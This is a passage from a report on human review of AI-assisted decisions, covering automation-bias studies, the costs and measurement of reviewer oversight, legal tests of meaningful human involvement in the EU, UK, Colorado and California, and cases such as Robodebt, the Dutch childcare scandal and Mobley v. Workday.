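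The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Professional pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. None of these accountability experiments used advice from a language model, which can supply a fluent justification for a wrong answer.

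Accountability can even make decisions worse if people try to guess what their audience wants, a risk that Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, draw from earlier research. If the licensing board asks reviewers to explain only their overrides, reviewers will learn that agreeing with the AI is safe. Fear of liability may have a similar effect. The board should therefore tell reviewers before they start that they will have to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those in which they followed the AI.

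### Whether to judge first or see the advice first

A common proposal for preventing anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this in a randomised trial with 70 doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first. The others answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gives these average scores:

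| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before they saw the AI's | 75% |
| Doctors answer first, then see the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors see the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the knee and heart studies by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians who judged first also did worse than those who saw the advice with the case. These results don't support the idea that judging first improves accuracy. But anchoring on advice usually helps when the advice is usually right. Researchers would have to report the cases where the advice was wrong separately to show whether judging first protects people from it.

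The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined for this, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's answers did not reliably prevent this anchoring. A board that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the AI's recommendation before giving it the reviewer's notes.

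Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis spent 723 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for the others, excluding six who had not followed the instructions. A similar percentage increase would add about eight minutes to an application that takes 54 minutes to review, or some 130 hours for 1,000 applications. But the first answers would give the board a record of what the AI changed. In the trial, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the AI's analysis, which nobody could have known without their first answers.

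### What the other remedies cost

**Prompts that force reflection** might require a reviewer to write down the best argument against a recommendation before she accepts it. At two minutes per file, this would take about 33 hours for 1,000 applications. A hurried reviewer can avoid the reflection by pasting the same sentence each time. Everett and colleagues designed their system to prompt reflection by listing where the doctor and the AI disagreed, but they gave this list to both groups, so their trial can't show whether it helped.

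**Explanations** take time to read and may reassure people without helping them. In Hood (2023), participants said they relied more on an AI when it explained more, but their actual reliance did not increase. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the hotline's tool had displayed its inputs, staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

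**Showing uncertainty** takes little extra work once engineers have calibrated the AI's confidence. But the radiologists saw exact probabilities and still did worse when the AI was unsure. A board could hide recommendations in the middle range, but reviewers would lose any information those recommendations contain.

**Planted test cases** are files with known answers and deliberately wrong recommendations that the board mixes in with real files. Forty of them would take 36 hours to review, plus preparation time. If reviewers catch 12, their true catch rate is probably between 18% and 45%, which is rough but much better than a guess. The board should use old or invented files so that no applicant suffers from a planted error. The planted files may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, in which case the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate after the board stops planting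 them.

**Protected time** requires the most resources of any remedy, since ten extra minutes per file adds up to 167 hours for 1,000 applications. Without it, reviewers can't do the checking that the other remedies require. But people don't learn how to weigh a prediction just by having more time. The radiologists had no explicit time limit, spent less than three minutes per patient on average and still misused the AI.

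### Why an override rate proves nothing

Managers may be tempted to judge reviewers by how often they override the AI, because the software records this automatically. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 applications and three teams review the same files:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| AI errors corrected | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 10 | 40 | 45 |
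| Final decisions right | 930 | 870 | 930 |

Teams A and B override the AI equally often, but A's final decisions are better than the AI's, while B's are worse. Team C overrides the AI more than twice as often as A and is equally accurate.

Setting a target override rate would do harm. If the board demanded 5%, a lazy team could meet it by reversing 50 recommendations at random. On average, that would correct five wrong recommendations and overturn 45 correct ones, leaving 860 correct decisions.

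The success rate of overrides is more informative, but it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. Four-fifths of team A's overrides were right, yet the team missed 60 of the AI's 100 errors. Its reviewers agreed with the AI in those 60 cases, so an audit of overrides alone would not find them.

### What the board would have to measure

For every application, the board needs to record the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's final decision and how long she took. It also needs auditors who can establish the right answer without knowing the recommendation or the decision.

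The auditors need to read only the overrides to find out whether reviewers improve on the AI, because the AI alone would have reached the same decision on every other file. Team A has 50 overrides, which would take 150 hours to read at three hours each. If 40 of them corrected the AI and 10 introduced new mistakes, that result would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

To find out how many errors the reviewers miss, the auditors also have to sample the 950 files on which team A followed the AI. Suppose they read 150 of these, which takes another 450 hours, and find nine mistakes. The full 950 then probably contain between 30 and 105 mistakes, so team A catches between 28% and 57% of the AI's errors. The board should report the results by type of case, because reviewers who catch misread dates may still miss bad judgements about foreign training. It will need planted cases to test whether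 reviewers catch errors too rare to appear in the sample.

To find out whether the AI helps the reviewers, the board has to withhold the AI's output on a random share of applications, perhaps one in ten, and have auditors check those decisions too. Judging these applications without the AI would also keep reviewers in practice, and a decline in their unaided accuracy from year to year could be an early sign that they are losing skill. With 100 such applications a year, though, the board could reliably detect only a large fall, of about 15 percentage points.

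## What the law accepts as a real human decision

A licensing board could take all these measurements and still be unable to show a court that a person made its decisions. To assess human involvement, judges and regulators look at whether a person had the authority to decide, what she considered besides the software's output, and whether the software had in effect settled the case before she saw it. Their legal tests rarely depend on how many errors reviewers catch.

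The tests share the idea of meaningful human review, by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, but the legal effect of that review differs. In European data protection law, a real human decision takes a case outside a prohibition. In Colorado, an employer can use evidence of a real human decision to show that a statute doesn't apply. The EU's AI Act requires employers to provide human oversight but doesn't exempt them for doing so.

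Suppose a hiring manager has 200 applications for one post, and software ranks them. She reads the top three files and hires the top-ranked applicant. Nobody reads the other 197, although she was free to read any of them and to hire anyone she liked. Whether the law counts this as her decision depends on where she works and, in several places, on which applicant complains.

### When a score is already the decision

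Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it. An institution may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

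European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. That reading would let any institution avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each decision. In the authorities' view, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

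In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company had calculated a score and another had acted on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have denied deciding anything and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judgment partly addresses the problem of many hands by putting the duty to explain on the company that can explain.

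The Court set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Any institution can count how often its reviewers follow a low score, but the count is as ambiguous as an override rate, because reviewers who almost always follow a low score may be copying the AI or may have read every file and agreed with it.

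The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with that ambiguity in April 2023 by looking at what Uber's staff had done. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said trained staff had reviewed the flags, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court concluded that the human role had been little more than symbolic.

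After this ruling, an employer needs evidence of who reviewed the case and what they did, not just an organisation chart with a person in it. The hiring manager could probably produce that evidence for the three people whose files she read, but for the other 197, nobody considered anything except the ranking.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A ranking of job applicants is profiling, so relying on one counts towards treating the decision as automated.

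The wording rules out a bare signature, but failing the test now has milder consequences than in the EU. Britain generally allows automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British employer whose manager reviewed decisions only as a formality may have done nothing unlawful if it offered these safeguards. The employer most at risk is one that left out the safeguards because it assumed the manager's involvement made them unnecessary.

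The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has long advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, take other factors into account and have the power to go against it. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement, so an arrangement could gain or lose that status without any change in what reviewers do.

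### The EU AI Act and the duty to provide oversight

Under the EU AI Act, the purpose of the software matters more than how any one decision came about. The Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including hiring and education, and the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following:

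- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The organisation that uses the system must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require this for job applicants.

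Some of these abilities are easier to provide than others. A vendor can build a button that reverses a recommendation, and an auditor can check that it works. Awareness of overreliance is harder to check and may do little to prevent it. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid was fallible but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

A system with a listed use can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that ranks applicants. Under draft guidelines from 2026, human involvement does not remove high-risk status. The hiring manager's employer would therefore have the same duties whether she read three files or all 200.

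This gives an employer no legal reason to appoint a token reviewer, which is an advantage over tests that offer an exemption. But an employer can meet all the Article 14 duties and still make a solely automated decision in a particular case, so applicants in the EU still need the protection of Article 22.

### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out to employers in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026).

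An effect on the outcome is difficult to prove. If the manager hires the top-ranked applicant, she may have followed the ranking or reached the same view on her own. The statute lets the attorney general make rules about this, including presumptions, and the state's Department of Law adopted them on 19 November 2026.

Under the adopted Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an output influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney's 2026 newsletter for recruiters, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). A recruiter who has seen the score so has to show that it did not influence the decision. Software can also have a material influence by filtering or narrowing what the decision-maker considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates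 Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A manager who mainly interviews the highest-ranked candidates may therefore bring the ranking under the law.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out her own review;
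- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output also counts.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score influenced her, because she saw it while deciding. She can probably rebut that presumption if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

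Earlier drafts show that the department was unsure how strict the standard should be. In August it published two alternatives and invited comments on which to adopt. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, companies would find the second easier to satisfy with the tools they already used. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that an interim draft in October applied the presumption only if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision matched it. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, applies the presumption once the employer has reviewed the output.

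Businesses objected to the presumption that an output influenced a decision if the two match. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, a September letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that such a match does not prove that one caused the other. He is right, since two competent judges of the same file will often agree. But only the employer, not the applicant, can see what the manager did, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for evidence. This is especially so because the presumption determines only whether the law's duties apply, not whether anyone discriminated.

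### The review after a rejection

If the presumption stands, the employer has several duties. It must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the software. After a rejection, it has 30 days to send a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can also correct inaccurate personal data, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Staney gives the deadlines in the adopted rules:

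| Event | Employer's deadline |
|---|---|
| Adverse decision | 30 days to send the disclosure |
| Request for more information | 15 days to answer |
| Request for human review | 10 days to confirm it, 45 days to complete it |

An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gave examples of acceptable disclosures. An employer might explain that it gave the software's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. Merely citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been specific enough.

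The statute's own definition of meaningful human review applies to this later stage. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the software's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The adopted rules also bar AI from assisting in the review.

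The ban on AI assistance makes the second decision more independent than the first, but the reviewer may still anchor on the original output because she has to understand it. In the displacement arrangement that Cabitza and colleagues simulated, by contrast, the second clinician knew neither the AI's answer nor that anyone had disagreed. The ban also rules out helpful uses of AI, such as checking whether the reviewer has overlooked a document.

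Timing is another weakness. An applicant who receives her notice on day 30 and asks for a review the same day may wait until day 75 for the result. By then, the person the manager hired may have been at work for weeks. Reconsideration is worth much more to someone who has lost a benefit or a credit line, because the institution can restore it.

Employers have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a firm rejects 10,000 applicants a year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 54 minutes, the firm needs 450 hours a year for reviews. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rules take account of the cost, the potential harm to the person, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, and a company that declines must support its decision with specific evidence.

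### Who is exempt, and whether anyone can enforce the rules

The four cases at the beginning fare very differently under Colorado's statute.

The statute covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It therefore applies to the employer with the ranking program but not to the journal. The hospital is largely exempt because the main provisions apply to organisations under the federal health privacy law only when they make employment decisions, and do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. The benefits agency decides on a covered matter, but it could argue that its fraud score is exempt because the statute excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The licensing board is covered only if a professional licence counts as an essential government service.

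Insurers that follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records and appeals.

Colorado's exemption for summaries matters most to who really decides. A tool used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review falls outside the definition of automated decision-making technology. A recruiter who reads only AI summaries may therefore have no duties to applicants under this law, as long as the software gives no score or recommendation. Yet a summary that omits a candidate's best work could lose her the job just as a low score could. In *Tickner*, the minister's reliance on a summary invalidated his decision. The exemption avoids regulating routine office software, but it also excludes one of the main ways AI can shape a judgement.

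The statute applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but in early December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that they still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and a filing with the secretary of state, and would become final 20 days after publication.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so before acting, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Applicants get no new right to sue. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the department $46,190, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of one extra employee.

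A court order limits enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on its side. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge approved a delay later that month, which both xAI and the state had requested. The attorney general cannot begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days to make that request after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement. Moore & Van Allen read the order as delaying enforcement of the new statute too, and note that xAI might never file the request.

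Even without the order, enforcement may be light at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but complains that the promise is not binding and that the department has not defined the phrase. Applicants could make the same complaint, since they can't tell which violations the state will overlook.

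### California's higher threshold

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls Colorado's and California's thresholds vastly different. A score that is one real factor among several can fall under Colorado's law but not California's.

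Under the California regulations, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business that meets these conditions does not have to give people the notices and other rights that come with automated decisions. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) cited California's wording when it urged Colorado to tighten its definition. It also wanted a clear presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority to decide.

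If the law presumed a real human decision whenever a person had the authority to make one, the presumption would be easy to satisfy and would show little about whether the person had used that authority. The hiring manager, for example, had full authority over all 200 applications but used it on only three.

In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people by AI alone. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) mentions new state laws on AI in terminations, along with others on layoffs and workplace surveillance. The strength of any such ban depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. The word "solely" in Article 22 has long raised the same problem.

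### One manager under five laws

Suppose the 200 applicants complain about the manager's decision, and each law is in force. A court could disagree with some of these results, but they are the likeliest readings:

| Law | What matters | Likely result | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Whether the ranking alone decided, or she drew strongly on it | Human decision for the three she read, automated for the other 197 | A legal basis for automating the 197 rejections, usually with a right to human intervention |
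| UK GDPR | Whether her involvement was meaningful | The same split | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest |
| EU AI Act | What the software is for | High-risk, whatever she did | Oversight by competent, trained people with authority |
| Colorado | Whether she saw the ranking, and what else she examined | Presumption applies and is hard to rebut | Notice, an explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
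| California | Whether the software substantially replaced her judgement | Probably not for the three, arguably yes for the 197 | For any automated decisions, notice and access to information, and sometimes an opt-out |

The split between the three and the 197 arises because the manager made one hire but rejected 199 people. The applicant in second place lost after a person compared her file with the winner's, but the applicant in 47th place lost when the software ranked her there, and nothing the manager did later could have helped her. An employer that calls the whole process a human decision is considering only the final choice.

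Colorado's result is less certain than it appears in the table, because she falls between the two versions of the state's hiring example. In one, the manager looks only at the ranking and can't rebut the presumption. In the other, the manager studies every candidate and probably can. Whether her three files out of 200 are "substantial information" may depend on which applicant complains, the second or the 47th.

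She could improve her position under most of these laws by reading more files. At ten minutes each, the 197 files below the top three would take her about 33 hours. If she has only five hours, she could read 30 of them at random. That would not give every applicant a human decision, but it might reveal that the software was ranking good candidates too low.

### Whether the tests reward paperwork

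An employer could pass these tests by documenting a review that adds nothing. Time, authority, expertise and access to other information make good review possible, but they don't guarantee it. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied had time and expertise, yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. With decent records, their employer could probably have satisfied most of Colorado's list.

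Counting disagreement as evidence, as Colorado is willing to do, carries the same risk as setting a target override rate. A manager could reject the software's first choice now and then just to have disagreement on file. If the software usually ranks candidates well, she would look more independent while hiring worse people, and the candidates she passed over would lose a job just to improve the employer's records. The October draft would have made this more tempting, because choosing the second name would have avoided the presumption altogether.

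The later human review could develop the same fault. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at Colorado's public hearing in October asked whether regulators should judge such a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Counting changed outcomes would be simple, but a reversal rate has the same weakness as an override rate.

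The objection is weaker against Colorado's law than against the GDPR or California's rules, because employers in Colorado have less to gain by pretending that a human decides. An employer that can't rebut the presumption has to send notices, explain rejections and offer to reconsider them. Many employers may find this cheaper than proving that every manager decides independently. Under the GDPR, failing to prove this could make the rejections unlawful, so employers have more to gain from a symbolic reviewer. They have the least reason to pretend under the AI Act, because no amount of human involvement brings an exemption.

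Records can also be useful even if people keep them for legal reasons. Without them, the Amsterdam court could not have been satisfied that anyone had reviewed the drivers' cases, however careful Uber's staff had been. Useful records would look different if the reviewer had merely copied the AI. A time log doesn't meet this test, because a person can leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it.

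A choice written down before the ranking appears is much better evidence. If the manager shortlists candidates from the files and locks her list before opening the software's ranking, the employer can show what she thought without it. This works only if she has time to look at all the files first, and an employer that bought ranking software to avoid that work is unlikely to give her the time.

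## Who answers when an assisted decision goes wrong

Such records matter most once somebody complains. A court or an inquiry then has to establish who made the decision, who could have known it was wrong, who had to explain it, and what the person harmed should receive. Official inquiries have largely answered those questions for one government programme in Australia and one in the Netherlands. An American lawsuit over hiring software and a dispute over the selection of junior doctors are still unresolved, partly because private companies own the tools and hold much of the evidence.

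### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government reclaimed welfare benefits under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. Its software divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each fortnight she received benefits.

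Before Robodebt, staff treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the woman and left her to find payslips that might be years old. If she didn't reply, the software calculated her debt from the average. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Ministers and senior officials chose this method and had good reason to know it was unlawful. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing of this advice and that officials later misled the ombudsman. From 2017 Terry Carney, who heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his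 rulings stayed unpublished. It kept sending the same demands to other people.

Deanna Amato learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, officials obtained her actual pay records and found that she owed A$1.48. The government conceded in November 2019 that the original debt was unlawful. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid the money it had collected and added A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A public-service inquiry found that 12 current or former officials had breached their code of conduct, but could not penalise those who had left.

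In the scheme's first year, staff applied averages by hand, and those debts had the same legal defect. Having a person decide every case would therefore not have been enough. A caseworker could have protected people only if she had been free to reject the averaging method as well as the result.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and machine learning played a part. From 2013, a model trained on past applications gave new ones a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. They could ask parents for more documents but could not tell them what had raised suspicion or judge whether it was a good reason.

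One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Officials and judges read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of her costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The scores alone did not ruin anyone, and many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through the model. Blaming the whole scandal on an algorithm therefore excuses the people who chose and enforced the all-or-nothing rule.

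A parliamentary committee avoided that mistake in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. People in several of these institutions could have known about the injustice. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensating a group of families, and a tax authority lawyer gave similar advice, which her superiors did not follow. Some parents who asked for their files received almost completely blacked-out pages. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

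The government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. That is a severe consequence by Bovens's definition, but an election was already due two months later, and the same prime minister returned to office. Many parents waited years for full compensation.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In both scandals the state made the decision, whatever its officials claimed about the details. Responsibility is harder to assign in Derek Mobley's lawsuit because a software company and its customers each had a part in what happened to him. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, and every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

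He sued Workday in 2023. His surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Workday replied that it only sells software and that federal discrimination laws do not cover it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes cover "any agent" of an employer, and she reasoned that an employer can make a software company its agent by giving it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used it unknowingly would have no intent to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination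 if the law did not reach the vendor.

On 22 June 2026 Lin let more of the case proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that applicants may use California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Lin also rejected the argument that Workday's liability under that law depends on its customers' liability, so a vendor answers directly for its own part. She allowed one applicant to claim that the software inferred poor health from signs such as medical leave. She removed another applicant's race claim and a theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

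Lin has decided that applicants may try to prove their case, but none of these rulings is a finding that Workday's tools discriminated. When a company asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in it are true.

The plaintiffs still have to show that they can do so together. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups. Their main argument, as summarised by lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers, so one trial could settle whether it was biased. They also argue that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

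Workday opposed the applicants on 10 November, arguing that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That point is fair, since most job applications fail anyway. But an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether software scored her, and Workday and its customers hold the records that might show it.

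Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday wants members of the age group to remain free to bring separate cases if she breaks it up. Most of them would gain little from this, because few people can afford to sue over one rejected application.

Under American law, an employer is responsible for a discriminatory outcome whether it built the tool or bought it, as Montgomery notes, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that it relied on a product the vendor had tested. Workday, a vendor, told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". *Mobley* will test whether a vendor can avoid liability on that ground.

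### An applicant who could not find out

Chad Markey had trouble even establishing that a tool had scored him. American medical graduates must complete a residency, a period of paid training, before practising independently. Markey applied to 82 programmes for the 2025–26 cycle with good grades, at least ten published papers and strong references, and was surprised by how many rejected him. His record classed his three leaves of absence as "voluntary", though he had taken them because of an autoimmune disease that at one point left him unable to walk for six months.

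He suspected Cortex, a screening tool made by the company Thalamus. ENTtoday reports that a partnership with the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) had just widened access to it. The AAMC says that Cortex reads grades from scanned transcripts and converts them into percentiles so that programmes can compare applicants from different schools. Thalamus also advertises in *Cortex Application Screening* that the tool uses AI to analyse letters of recommendation.

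Cortex displayed some grades wrongly. According to Labor Days, a law firm's employment column, the company's chief executive told *Wired* that this happened on screen when users clicked too fast. Nobody has established that Cortex harmed Markey's application, and Thalamus denies using an algorithm to score or rank any applicants in that cycle.

Markey requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. He then used AI coding assistants to build a tool based on the company's patents and tested it on 6,000 invented applicants. The tool rated medical explanations for a leave of absence much more highly than "personal reasons". This is good evidence about the tool he built, but what the company sells may differ from what its patents describe.

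Futurism calls what happened next a "smoking gun". Markey emailed programmes directly, ten hospitals responded enthusiastically, and he got a place at Columbia. This suggests the programmes had overlooked a good candidate, but a tired human reader could have missed him as easily as Cortex could. Only five of the 82 programmes confirmed to *Wired* that they had not used the tool, which does not mean that the other 77 had. No court or regulator has ruled on who or what decided against him, and he got his place through his own persistence rather than an appeal.

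### Whether learning systems leave nobody to blame

Suppose an inquiry could see everything in a case like Markey's, and found that a learning system had picked up a bad pattern that nobody designed or could have foreseen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody could then fairly take the blame. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
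2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer specified how it works, and an operator who follows the manual can predict what it will do.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data, according to rules that no programmer wrote and often nobody can read.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent some of its mistakes.
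5. For those mistakes, nobody meets the condition for blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using learning machines or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill. This gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people share the fault, because here no one is at fault.

The most direct reply is to accept the third and fourth steps but deny that they settle the matter. Whoever deploys a system knowing it will make some mistakes can answer for that choice, as with the skin-cancer detector that Cooper and colleagues imagined. The law has long treated keepers of dangerous animals this way. Someone who keeps a tiger has to compensate the person it bites, even if nobody could have predicted the bite.

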